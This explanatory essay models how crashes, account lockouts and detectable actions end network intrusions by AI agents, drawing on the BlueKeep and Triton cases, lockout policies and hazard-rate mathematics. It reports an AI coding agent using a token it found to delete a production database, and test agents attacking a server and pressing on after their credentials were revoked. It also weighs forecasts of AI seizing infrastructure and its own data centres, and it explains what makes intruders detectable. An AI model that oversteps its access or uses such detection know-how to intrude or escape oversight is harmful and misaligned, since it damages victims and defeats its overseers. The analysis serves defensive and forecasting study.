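# Irrecoverable errors in network intrusions by AI agents: crashed services, lockouts and noisy actions

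## What a network intrusion is and why some errors in it are final

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, usually for a purpose such as copying files, moving money or shutting down machines. The intruder used to be a person or a small team working with ready-made tools, but can now also be an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. In practice, a language model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats.

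Such a loop works well where failures do little harm, because the agent can read what went wrong and try again. In an intrusion, however, the agent may crash the program it was getting in through, lock the account it was using, or attract the attention of defenders whose job is to remove it, and then it may be unable to try again. How much do such errors lower the chance of finishing a long intrusion?

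### One intrusion from beginning to end

A hypothetical company makes industrial pumps and employs 400 people. Most of its computers are on an internal network that outsiders cannot reach directly, but a few must be reachable from the internet. These run services, which are programs that stay on all the time and answer requests from other computers. The company's services are its website, its mail server and the gateway through which sales staff log in from home.

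The intruder starts by finding out which of the company's systems can be reached from outside. The gateway runs old software with a known flaw. An exploit is code or specially built input that uses such a flaw to make a program do something its makers never intended, typically run the intruder's commands. If the exploit works, the intruder has a foothold, which is a machine or account it controls inside the network.

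It could also have come in with a credential, which proves identity to a computer. A credential can be a username and password, or a digital token that a program presents instead. Companies discourage password guessing with account lockout, which blocks an account after a set number of failed sign-ins. According to Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold*, a Windows administrator can set that number from 1 to 999 or turn lockout off, and a locked account stays locked until someone resets it or a set time runs out.

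A foothold on the gateway may give the intruder only the rights of one minor program, so it looks for wider rights by exploiting another flaw or finding an administrator's password left in a file. With those rights it moves to other machines, perhaps the file server and then the server that manages every account in the company. Each move may need a new exploit or credential. Finally, it finds the pump designs and copies them out.

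Throughout the intrusion, monitoring software on the company's machines may raise an alert, a notice that something suspicious has happened. The security team, which in a firm of this size might be two people and an outside contractor, then decides whether the alert points to a real intruder. If they conclude that it does, they disconnect machines, cancel passwords and repair the flaw, a response called eviction.

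MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intruders' methods. Its matrix for company networks divides an intrusion into fourteen stages, from reconnaissance to impact. The security company Palo Alto Networks describes "lateral movement" as moving through the victim's environment and "persistence" as maintaining a foothold. The matrix includes persistence and defense evasion (avoiding detection) because intruders can easily lose access after gaining it.

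The length of an intrusion matters as much as the order of its steps. The British government's AI Security Institute has built a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, called "The Last Ones". It imitates a corporate network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. A step here is a stage that the intrusion must get past, and it may take many actions. An action is one command, request or login attempt. Everything the intruder does against the pump company, from first contact to success or loss of access, is one attempt. If the same intruder also attacks the company's suppliers with the same tools and stolen passwords, and for the same purpose, the attempts together make up a campaign.

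### The same mistake in two places

Suppose the pump company has an AI agent of its own, which writes software for the accounts department. The agent runs a new program, which stops with an error because it looked for a file in the wrong folder. The agent reads the error message, corrects the folder and runs the program again. Nothing outside its workspace has changed, and a tenth run takes about as much effort as the first.

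Suppose the intruding agent sends the gateway an exploit with one detail wrong. Quite possibly nothing happens, and it can correct the detail as the coding agent did. But the gateway may also crash. Then the agent has nothing left to send an exploit to, the sales staff cannot log in, and somebody in IT opens the logs to see why. MITRE's *Exploitation of Remote Services* (2025), guidance for defenders, recommends treating an incoming connection to a service as a sign of probable exploitation if a crash or abnormal restart soon follows and the machine shows other suspicious behaviour.

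An error is recoverable if the intruder can try the same step again, and final if it ends the attempt, either because it destroyed the intruder's access or because the defenders remove the intruder. The final-error rate is the chance that one try at a step ends the attempt. These terms describe an error's consequences, not its size. For example, a malformed request that crashes a gateway is recoverable if the gateway restarts by itself while nobody is on duty, but final if the gateway stays down until an engineer inspects it and installs the missing update.

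*Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes a related point about agents in general. A user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's wrong action changes something outside the conversation. The paper adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections remain possible later. Intrusions are especially exposed to this problem because their steps depend on one another. An intruder that has spent hours working inward from a gateway may lose all that progress if it loses access to the gateway.

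Some harm remains even after a perfect repair. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) write in *Can You Undo It?* that an action is fully undone only if no outside party has seen the change or acted on it. They are writing about ordinary software tools, but the condition also applies to intrusions. A crashed gateway can be running again in a minute, but an analyst who saw the crash still knows it happened. Successful actions can harm an intruder for the same reason. A noisy action is one that leaves a trace likely to raise an alert, whether or not the action worked. An intruder may get the list of accounts it requested, then lose its foothold an hour later because the request was detected.

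Ordinary tests of AI agents contain little of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, measures how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete half the time. It also rates many of its tasks for sixteen kinds of "messiness", and several of these fit network intrusions. One, "irreversible mistake availability", is whether a fairly weak practitioner, at the 20th percentile, would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work. Others are whether the agent would find it hard to return to the starting state and whether an opponent actively exploits the agent's weaknesses.

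The rated tasks averaged 3.2 of the sixteen factors, and none scored above 8. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than the task's length alone would predict. That figure combines all sixteen factors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of irreversibility. No task in the set required competing with people or other agents, as intruding on a defended network does from the start.

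### A difference of degree

Even benign agents cannot always start over. In 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database (the live data a business runs on) of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for rental companies. The deletion took a single request and lasted nine seconds, by the founder's account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. In the hosting company Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to order the deletion. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the route the agent took had no undo.

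PocketOS suffered more than 30 hours of disruption, but Railway, the host, recovered the data, which the agent could not do. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used. I think whoever runs a system largely decides which mistakes on it can be undone.

Railway wants its customers to be able to undo their mistakes and can build its systems to allow this, whereas a company under attack has good reason to prevent an intruder from undoing theirs.

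Irreversible actions seem to be rare in everyday use. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically actions like sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and almost half of them came from software engineering. The figure also includes correct actions, so it does not measure how often agents make errors they cannot undo.

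Being able to retry does not guarantee recovery either. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 recorded runs in software engineering, computer use and science in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Agents solved the task after their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. The study counted a decision as a mistake only if it took the run off every path to a solution, so it probably leaves out many small slips that agents fixed. Software agents often recovered without recognising their errors, because feedback from the environment caught what their reasoning had missed. Computer-use agents tended to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck. An intruder facing a service that has stopped responding is probably closer to the computer-use case.

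An error that can't be undone hurts an agent only in runs where it would otherwise have recovered. Such errors therefore take away much of the advantage of an agent that is good at repairing its mistakes, but change little for one that rarely recovers.

Many errors in an intrusion allow another try. Tarleton State University's *AC-7*, an ordinary lockout rule, requires accounts to be locked for at least 15 minutes after ten failed sign-ins, with a reset by an administrator optional. Under the minimum version, an intruder loses only those 15 minutes, provided nobody investigates. Crashed services often come back too. The detection advice in MITRE's *Endpoint Denial of Service* covers services that restart or fail repeatedly after exploitation as well as those that crash. Even eviction may end one attempt without ending the campaign. OpenAI reports that after its own test agents overloaded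 an internal server on 4 July 2026, responders found the compromise and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents began exploiting another flaw on 8 July.

### Why the size of the effect matters

Even a rare error can make many long intrusions fail, because the intruder has to avoid it at every step. If each of 32 steps carried a 2% chance of a final error, and nothing else went wrong, almost half of all attempts would fail. The 2% is only an illustration. The real rate has to be measured, and it will differ between a neglected server and a bank.

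The best-known test results do not show how often final errors occur. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps of the cyber range "The Last Ones" in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. But the range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have triggered alerts, so its success rate leaves out most of the final errors that defenders cause. For the same reasons, the AI Security Institute declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

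The security company Irregular argues in *CyScenarioBench*, a proposal for longer and more realistic tests, that a short time frame removes the accumulation of errors and the strategic dead ends that are common in practice. A model may handle reconnaissance, exploitation and gaining wider rights as separate exercises and still fail to chain them together. Multiplying the scores from the separate exercises would not account for that failure or for detection.

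Forecasts in which AI systems seize networks or infrastructure depend heavily on the rate of final errors. Taking control of a power grid, or of the data centres on which an AI system runs, would require many long intrusions, often against organisations with competent security teams. A forecaster who uses success rates from coding tasks or undefended ranges in effect assumes that defenders cause no final errors. If the true rate of such errors is even a few per cent per step, far fewer of those intrusions will succeed. A large number of cheap attempts could make up the difference, though less easily if each failure warns the remaining targets. Conversely, a forecaster who counts every crash and every alert as the end of an attempt will conclude that long intrusions hardly ever succeed, and will be wrong wherever services restart automatically and nobody reads the logs.

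## What a crash, a lockout or an alarm costs the intruder

An estimate of the final-error rate has to separate the errors that end an attempt from those that only slow it down. For each error, it helps to ask what the intruder has lost and when, if ever, it can get it back. The losses fall on a rough scale of five, here with examples from the pump company:

1. A delay. The gateway crashes but is running again a minute later, and the intruder can repeat the same try.
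2. One route. The gateway stays down, though the mail server may offer another way in.
3. One credential. A stolen password stops working, which closes off everything that only that account could reach.
4. The foothold. The intruder loses control of the machine or account it was working from and, unless it has another, is back outside the network.
5. The whole campaign. Defenders learn enough about the intruder's tools or servers to spoil its attempts on other companies too.

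A delay is recoverable by definition. An intruder can recover from losing a route, a credential or a foothold only if it has another that will work. An intruder that has just arrived often has only one of each, so an early error is more likely to be irrecoverable than the same error a week later.

Crashes, lockouts and alarms do not have fixed places on this scale. A crash can cost anything from a minute to a campaign.

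### Why exploits crash things

Most crashes come from memory corruption flaws, which let outside input overwrite parts of a running program's memory. That memory includes addresses that direct the processor to the next piece of code, and an exploit can overwrite one to send the processor to the intruder's code instead. To work, the exploit has to match the program's memory layout, which differs between versions and often changes each time the program starts. If the exploit assumes the wrong layout, the processor jumps to a location with no usable code and the operating system stops the program. If the corrupted memory belongs to the core of the operating system, the whole machine crashes.

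Exploiting other flaws doesn't damage memory. A badly written website may pass whatever a visitor types straight to its database as a command. An intruder who gets such a command wrong usually receives an error message, and the website keeps working for everyone else. The intruder is then in much the same position as the coding agent that looked in the wrong folder.

The developers of Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits for security testing, grade every exploit by its potential impact on the target. The top grade, "excellent", is for exploits that will never crash the service, which excludes typical memory-corruption exploits except in extraordinary circumstances. The next three grades ("great", "good" and "normal") depend largely on whether the exploit can detect the target's software version or has to assume one. An "average" exploit is generally unreliable but works at least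 half the time on common platforms, and a "low" one works less than half the time. The bottom grade, "manual", includes unstable exploits that succeed 15% of the time or less and mostly just crash the service.

The risk of a crash therefore varies enormously with the type of flaw, so a single crash rate for "exploits" would mean very little. The grades don't provide a final-error rate either. According to *Using Exploits*, a manual from Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, a grade reflects how likely the exploit is to disrupt the service. But the percentages are success rates, and a failed exploit doesn't necessarily crash anything. An exploit that works 40% of the time might crash its target in nearly all of its failures or in hardly any.

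Rapid7 (2012) distinguishes an exploit's success rate from the stability of the target afterwards. It adds that some exploits may work on the first try but not the second. In that case, the intruder can lose a route after a failure even though the service never went down.

The grades also describe exploits that other people have tested. An exploit that an AI agent writes during an intrusion has no test record, and its first version is probably less reliable than a published exploit.

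### When a crashed service comes back

How long a crash lasts depends mainly on how the administrators set up the machine. Many services start again automatically after a failure, and many machines reboot after a system crash. In *Definition of Module Reliability, Side Effects, and Stability* (2019), Metasploit's developers give separate labels to exploits that may crash a service which then restarts and exploits that may leave it down, and they make the same distinction for whole operating systems.

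A crash can even help the intruder. Rapid7's *10 Hottest Metasploit Exploit and Auxiliary Modules in April* (2012) describes an old Windows 2000 exploit that tended to reboot the target when it failed. After that short delay, the next try would succeed.

Besides taking time, a restart clears the crashed program's memory, so an intruder whose foothold existed only in that memory has to get in again. A monitoring system that records the service as healthy after thirty seconds does not show that the foothold was lost.

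### BlueKeep, 2019

A crash can leave a copy of the attack behind, because Windows can save the contents of memory when it crashes, in a file called a crash dump. In 2019, one of these files helped expose a criminal campaign.

BlueKeep is a flaw in the Windows service that lets people use a computer remotely. Microsoft released a fix on 14 May 2019, and an exploit appeared in Metasploit on 6 September. Microsoft's monitoring recorded a rise in crashes of the service from 10 to 100 a day starting that day, according to its report *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks, explained* (2019). Security researcher Kevin Beaumont had honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attacks, running around the world, and they began to crash on 23 October. They had crashed 66 times by 2 November, when he realised that BlueKeep attacks were the cause, TechTarget reported.

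He gave a crash dump to the security company Kryptos Logic. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) reports that the dump contained more than 19,000 memory blocks of a kind that should number fewer than 100. The intruders had filled the machine's memory with copies of an exploit whose code matched the one in Metasploit. The code ended with a command to download more code from the intruders' server. The analysts followed a chain of such downloads to the last program, which mined cryptocurrency. Microsoft's researchers then found that a September mining campaign had used the same control servers, and concluded that the same people were probably responsible for both.

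With each crash, the intruders lost a route into a decoy that held nothing of value. The dump harmed them far more, because it gave investigators the exploit, the payload and the address of a server. According to Tech Monitor, Beaumont wrote on 4 November that all the BlueKeep activity he could see had stopped since he published. He could see only what reached his decoys, so the intruders may have carried on elsewhere or changed methods. Microsoft warned that BlueKeep exploits can work without leaving obvious traces, so the failures may well have been easier to find than the successes.

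Still, a specialist who had built decoys for exactly this attack needed ten days and dozens of crashes to understand what was happening to them. An ordinary IT department would probably take longer, since its servers also crash for reasons other than attacks. Microsoft's count of 100 crashes a day doesn't resolve this, because nobody knows how many attempts caused them.

Kryptos Logic suggested that criminals had waited months to use BlueKeep because they knew they had "essentially one shot at using it at scale". If so, they expected exposure to lead to the worst outcome, the loss of the whole campaign. This is a guess about motives, and the company also mentioned that making money from mass exploitation is difficult.

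### Triton, 2017

The Triton operation was far more patient, but its own malware led to its discovery. In 2017 intruders worked their way through the networks of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia to its safety controllers, the computers that shut the process down if it becomes dangerous. There they installed malware that could have prevented such a shutdown. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the intrusion to a Russian government research institute.

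The Triton malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The shutdown led the owner to investigate, according to the security company FireEye's original report, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017). The investigators found both the intruders and the malware. Rob Lee, the head of the security company Dragos, said the intruders had been in the network since 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attacks Another Victim*.

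This happened in August, but the safety system had already shut the plant down once in June, on a Saturday evening when few staff were at work. Julian Gutmanis, who responded to the August outage, told a conference that the June investigation had been too narrow, CyberScoop reported. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, he says Schneider Electric, the maker of the controllers, blamed the June outage on a mechanical failure. The intruders kept their access for another two months and ran their programs several more times.

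The June shutdown thus at most delayed the intruders, while the August one exposed an operation that may have taken three years. In August they lost their foothold in the safety system and much of their secrecy, but they continued their campaign. According to the FBI, they later got back into a file server at the plant to find out how the plant had responded. US prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that the same group tried and failed to break into an American company between February and July 2018. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that they found the group inside a second facility.

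The difference between June and August was the quality of the investigation. An estimate for this kind of error therefore needs both the probability that an action causes a visible failure and the probability that someone traces the failure to an intruder. Two shutdowns and one discovery are far too few to estimate the second probability.

### Lockouts

An administrator sets the consequences of a lockout in advance. Margosis (2014), in *Configuring Account Lockout*, explains the two Windows settings that accompany the threshold of failed sign-ins. One sets how many minutes the lock lasts, and zero means that only an administrator can lift it. The other sets how long after a failed sign-in the count of failures resets to zero. A successful sign-in also resets the count.

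During a lockout, Windows rejects even the correct password. An intruder can therefore lose the use of a valid stolen password because its owner mistyped it, or because another agent on the same team was guessing passwords for the same account.

Limits on failed logins differ widely between organisations. Under the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, a system may normally accept no more than 100 failures in a row for one authenticator, which is a password, code generator or anything else that proves the user's identity. NIST chose that number to balance the risk of a lucky guess against the trouble of recovering accounts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. At the limit, the system must disable the authenticator, and the user has to link it to the account again before it will work.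 Agencies may also set lower limits.

According to Microsoft, a Windows domain, the set of accounts and machines that a company manages centrally, has no lockout by default because the threshold is zero until an administrator changes it. Microsoft says that new Windows computers with the updates of October 2022 or later block network sign-ins to the built-in administrator account for ten minutes after ten failed sign-ins within ten minutes. In Entra, Microsoft's cloud service for company accounts, the documented default is ten failures, or three for US government customers. The first lock lasts one minute, and later ones last longer if the failures continue.

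Microsoft also recommends a lockout threshold, which was 50 for Windows 7 and 5 for Windows 8. It raised the recommendation to 10 in 2014 because its support engineers had seen so many accidental lockouts. *Windows Server 2025, security baseline* (Munck, 2025) lowers it to 3 and keeps the lock at 15 minutes. The US defence rules in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Windows Server 2025 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) require a reviewer to record a fault if the threshold is above 3 or lockout is off.

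Margosis calculated that the old threshold of 50 allowed up to 200 guesses an hour. Three guesses every 15 minutes come to 12 an hour. Lockouts are therefore more likely under the newer recommendation, but each one lasts no longer than before. An intruder with 20 hours of work ahead of it loses little by waiting 15 minutes.

The alert often does the intruder more harm than the lockout itself, which may end at about the time an analyst starts investigating it. The security company Elastic supplies its customers with a ready-made rule, *Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected*, which checks every 15 minutes for an unusual number of sign-ins that failed because the account was locked. Elastic rates these alerts as high severity.

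A single lockout is weaker evidence, since employees often lock themselves out. Margosis mentions programs that keep trying a saved password after its owner has changed it, sometimes many times in quick succession. An AI agent would do much the same if it retried a failed sign-in the way it retries a failed software test. If one salesman at the pump company were locked out, he might have forgotten his password. Microsoft warns that automated guessing against every user could lock every account, and the help desk would get involved immediately if 400 employees were locked out.

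### Noisy actions

An intruder normally sees a crash or a lockout at once and can change its plans, but it usually gets no sign that it has set off an alarm. For example, if a request returns the right data and also raises an alarm, an AI agent sees only the data.

Monitoring software flags actions that differ from the normal behaviour of a machine or user. An accountant's computer connects to the same few servers every day, and an accountant hardly ever has a reason to scan a large number of machines to find out which services answer. People mistype passwords, but rarely on thirty accounts in a row. Other requests are odd only because of where they come from, such as a request for the list of all administrators from a laptop in the sales department.

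Defenders look for these differences. When Kryptos Logic investigated BlueKeep, it checked for a jump in scanning for the vulnerable service, like the one before the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, and found none. Margosis recommends actively monitoring failed sign-ins and having a response ready for password guessing. The FBI advises industrial plants to search their web server and network equipment logs for early reconnaissance.

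All of this can happen without the intruder making a mistake. The FBI also recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key switch on a safety controller is in the position that allows reprogramming. An intruder who uses that position may do everything correctly while the alarm is showing. In the BlueKeep campaign, some exploits successfully installed the mining program, but Microsoft's software then flagged it on machines in France, Russia, Italy and many other countries.

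Stolen passwords carry a similar risk. Microsoft's Entra service analyses internet traffic and behaviour around each sign-in, and by default it blocks sign-ins it classifies as malicious, even if the password is correct. Munck describes a Windows setting for managed administrator accounts under which a successful sign-in can trigger a password reset, a forced log-off or a reboot after a grace period. An intruder's own sign-in can therefore limit how long the stolen password works, even if no analyst notices the intrusion.

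In most cases, however, an alert hinders the intruder only if somebody reads it, connects it with an intrusion and acts before the intruder has finished. Administrators also scan networks and list accounts, so many alerts about these actions have innocent explanations.

The lockout durations in the table below come from the settings described above. The crash durations are rough judgements, because the sources give no measurements of how long crashed services stay down.

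| Error | Immediate loss | Usual duration | What makes it final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit fails, service keeps running | A delay, or one route if the exploit works only once | Seconds to minutes | The failed try leads defenders to the intruder |
| Service crashes and restarts | A delay, plus any foothold that existed only in the program's memory | Seconds to minutes | Someone examines the crash and finds the exploit, or the intruder cannot get in again |
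| Service or machine crashes and stays down | One route, plus any foothold on it | Until an engineer repairs it, often hours | The intruder has no other way in |
| Intruder's own software disrupts the victim's operations | Sometimes only a delay | Two months passed before discovery in the Triton case | Investigators look beyond mechanical causes |
| Timed lockout | One credential | 1 to 15 minutes at first | An alert about the lockout leads to the intruder's removal |
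| Lockout that a person has to lift | One credential | Until an administrator unlocks the account or the user links the authenticator again | The intruder has no other credential that will do |
| Scan or burst of failed sign-ins | None | The trace lasts as long as the logs | Defenders trace it to the foothold and remove the intruder |
| Successful but unusual action | None, or one credential if its use triggers a password reset | The trace lasts as long as the logs, and a reset is permanent | Defenders act on the alert in time, or the reset removes the last way in |
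| Any error that exposes shared tools or servers | Possibly the whole campaign | Until the intruder replaces them | Other targets block them or repair the flaw first |

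## How to calculate success when some errors are final

The usual way to estimate an agent's chance of finishing a long task is to multiply its chances of success at each step. If it gets each of n steps right with probability p, it finishes with probability pⁿ. The cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, so an agent that succeeds at each step 70% of the time would finish with probability 0.7³², or about once in 90,000 attempts.

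That calculation is right only if every error ends the attempt. An agent whose exploit fails can usually correct it and try again, and an agent that could always do so would eventually finish, however often it failed. With the same 70%, the chance of success can therefore be anywhere from 1 in 90,000 to near certainty, depending on how many of the errors are final.

### Success, recoverable error and final error

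Each try at a step succeeds with probability s, fails recoverably with probability r, or ends the attempt with probability f, the final-error rate. These are the only possible outcomes, so s + r + f = 1.

Suppose the agent can retry as often as it likes. It passes on its first try with probability s. To pass on the second, it needs a recoverable error followed by a success, which has probability rs. Passing on the third has probability r²s, and so on. These add up to s(1 + r + r² + ...), which equals s/(1 − r). Since 1 − r is the same as s + f, the chance of passing the step is:

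s / (s + f)

Recoverable errors no longer appear in the formula. They add time, but the result depends only on whether a success or a final error comes first.

With s = 0.7 and f = 0.01, the agent passes each step with probability 0.7/0.71, or 98.6%, and all 32 steps with probability 64%. The table gives results for other values of s and f.

| s | f | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing 32 steps |
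|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 (every error is final) | 70% | 0.001% |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 93.3% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 98.6% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 98.9% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 (no recoverable errors) | 99.0% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 99.3% | 80% |

Raising s from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only six percentage points, while halving f adds sixteen. Even an agent that never makes a recoverable error has only a 72% chance of success if f stays at 0.01. Only the ratio of f to s matters, so halving f has the same effect as doubling s, and s cannot double from 0.7 because it cannot exceed 1. A weak agent gains more from a higher s. At f = 0.01, going from s = 0.1 to s = 0.2 raises its chance of success over 32 steps from 5% to 21%. In practice, a more skilled agent probably also makes fewer final errors.

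Unlimited retries are rare. A lockout rule may allow three guesses, an exploit may work only once, and every try costs money. If the agent gives up after k tries, the series stops after k terms and the chance of passing a step is s(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r). With s = 0.7 and f = 0.01, the chance of completing all 32 steps is 4% with two tries per step, 29% with three and 59% with five. More tries add little, since even unlimited tries give only 64%.

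### When every action can raise an alarm

So far only failures have ended attempts, but a successful action can also raise an alarm that leads to eviction. Suppose every action has a probability q of ending the attempt, whether or not it works. To keep this risk apart from crashes, suppose also that no error is final in itself, so that s + r = 1, and that each try consists of one action. The agent passes on a given try if the action works and nobody removes it, with probability s(1 − q). It gets another try with probability r(1 − q). The same series as before gives:

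s(1 − q) / (1 − r(1 − q))

Even when every error is recoverable, retries lower the chance of success because each try risks detection. At q = 0.01, an agent with s = 0.7 completes 32 steps 63% of the time, compared with 5% for an agent with s = 0.1. The stronger agent needs about 46 tries on average, while the weaker one needs about 320, or ten per step.

Most tries take more than one action. If each took ten actions, with q still at 0.01 per action, the stronger agent's chance would fall from 63% to about 1%. The calculation therefore needs the number of actions as well as q. That number is easier to get from test logs than q, which depends on how often defenders notice an alert, believe it and respond in time.

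Both risks can apply at once. If 1% of tries crash something irreplaceable and 1% of actions lead to eviction, then s + r + f = 1 again and the same formula applies. An agent with s = 0.7 then completes the 32 steps 40% of the time.

### From steps to hours

The calculated chance of success depends on what counts as a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" into nine milestones and scores progress by those. If an agent has s = 0.7 and f = 0.01 at each step, its chance of finishing is 64%. If it has those same values at each milestone, its chance of finishing the same network is 88%. A final-error rate measured per milestone therefore can't be used per step, or vice versa.

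Measuring a task by its length in hours avoids this difficulty. In METR's tests, agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that this may be because each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far. An agent that had not yet failed would then be as likely to fail in the thousandth minute of a task as in the first, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying does not change with age.

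A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time completes two-day tasks a quarter of the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured task lengths of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data.

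These are minutes of human working time, so an agent that takes ten minutes to finish a task that takes a human two hours has still faced two hours of hazard.

Ord suggested that this happens because long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. He took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, many errors ended the task even though the agent could in principle have repaired them.

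*Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the web version of the essay, adds that halving an agent's hazard rate doubles the task length it can manage at every level of reliability. This is true if the hazard is constant, but Ord mistakenly extends it to any pattern of hazard. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, halving it more than doubles the length.

### Does the hazard fall as the task goes on?

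In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter than Ord's. This parameter, the shape, sets how the hazard changes over time. At a shape of 1 the hazard is constant, below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord now thinks that agents' hazard rates decline, because every model's shape was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

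With a Weibull curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^shape, where h is again the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The table compares the shapes.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% length | Constant hazard (shape 1) | AI agents (shape 0.6) | Humans (shape 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
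| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The Weibull curve triples Ord's original estimate of the chance of success on a task four times as long as one an agent can complete with 50% reliability. For short tasks, it lowers the estimate. Estimates at the extremes are very uncertain. Ord notes that the log-logistic curve, the type METR uses, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and that the two curves' estimates of the task length an agent can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

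Curves like these can't show that an intruder becomes safer after surviving its first few hours. Suppose that an intruder has a half-life of 40 hours on the half of all networks that are neglected, and 5 hours on the other half, which are well run. The hazard on each network is constant. Across both kinds, the intruder completes 55% of ten-hour intrusions. A single constant hazard would then predict 30% at twenty hours, but the true average is 38%. The average hazard falls because most of the intrusions that last that long are on neglected networks, even though no intruder becomes safer on the network it is in.

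Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, but at different rates. Under the paper's model of mixed difficulty, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 could come from tasks whose own hazards fall, stay constant or rise, and measuring the same curve more accurately would not show which.

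Running the same task several times can help show how much tasks differ in difficulty, because repeated runs of one task will tend to agree if the differences are large. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper under review that used repeated runs to correct for mixed difficulty and found shape parameters above 1, which would mean that the hazard rises during a task. The correction still assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and METR's data can't confirm that.

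A constant hazard is still a reasonable starting point for an estimate about one particular network. The Weibull figures suit estimates across many networks of unknown quality, but only if the mix of networks resembles METR's tasks, which is doubtful.

### Final errors as a competing hazard

METR's tasks and undefended cyber ranges mostly measure whether an agent can do the work. On a defended network, a capable agent may still lose its access. Statisticians call such risks competing hazards because the first one to occur determines the outcome.

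If final errors are independent of the agent's other failures, the chances of avoiding each multiply. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on an undefended version of a task, and final errors alone would give it a half-life of 10 hours. A 20-hour intrusion, about as long as "The Last Ones" takes a human, spans the first half-life once and the second twice. The chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%, while a forecaster who relied on the undefended test would have predicted 50%.

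Hazard rates add, so the agent's overall half-life is 1/(1/20 + 1/10), or 6 hours 40 minutes. The hazard from final errors is twice the hazard from the work, so final errors would end two thirds of the failed attempts. Doubling the agent's half-life on the work to 40 hours would raise its chance of success from 12.5% to 18%. Doubling the half-life of final errors would raise it to 25%, the same chance the agent would have with perfect skill at the work.

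A declining hazard for the work makes less difference here than the previous table suggests. Ignoring final errors, the agent would complete a 40-hour intrusion 25% of the time with a constant hazard and 35% of the time with a declining one (shape 0.6). But it would avoid a final error for 40 hours only 6% of the time, so its overall chance of success is about 2% in both cases. The hazard from final errors may also change during an intrusion. An intruder that gains spare footholds can lose one without losing all access, but it also leaves more traces in the logs. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

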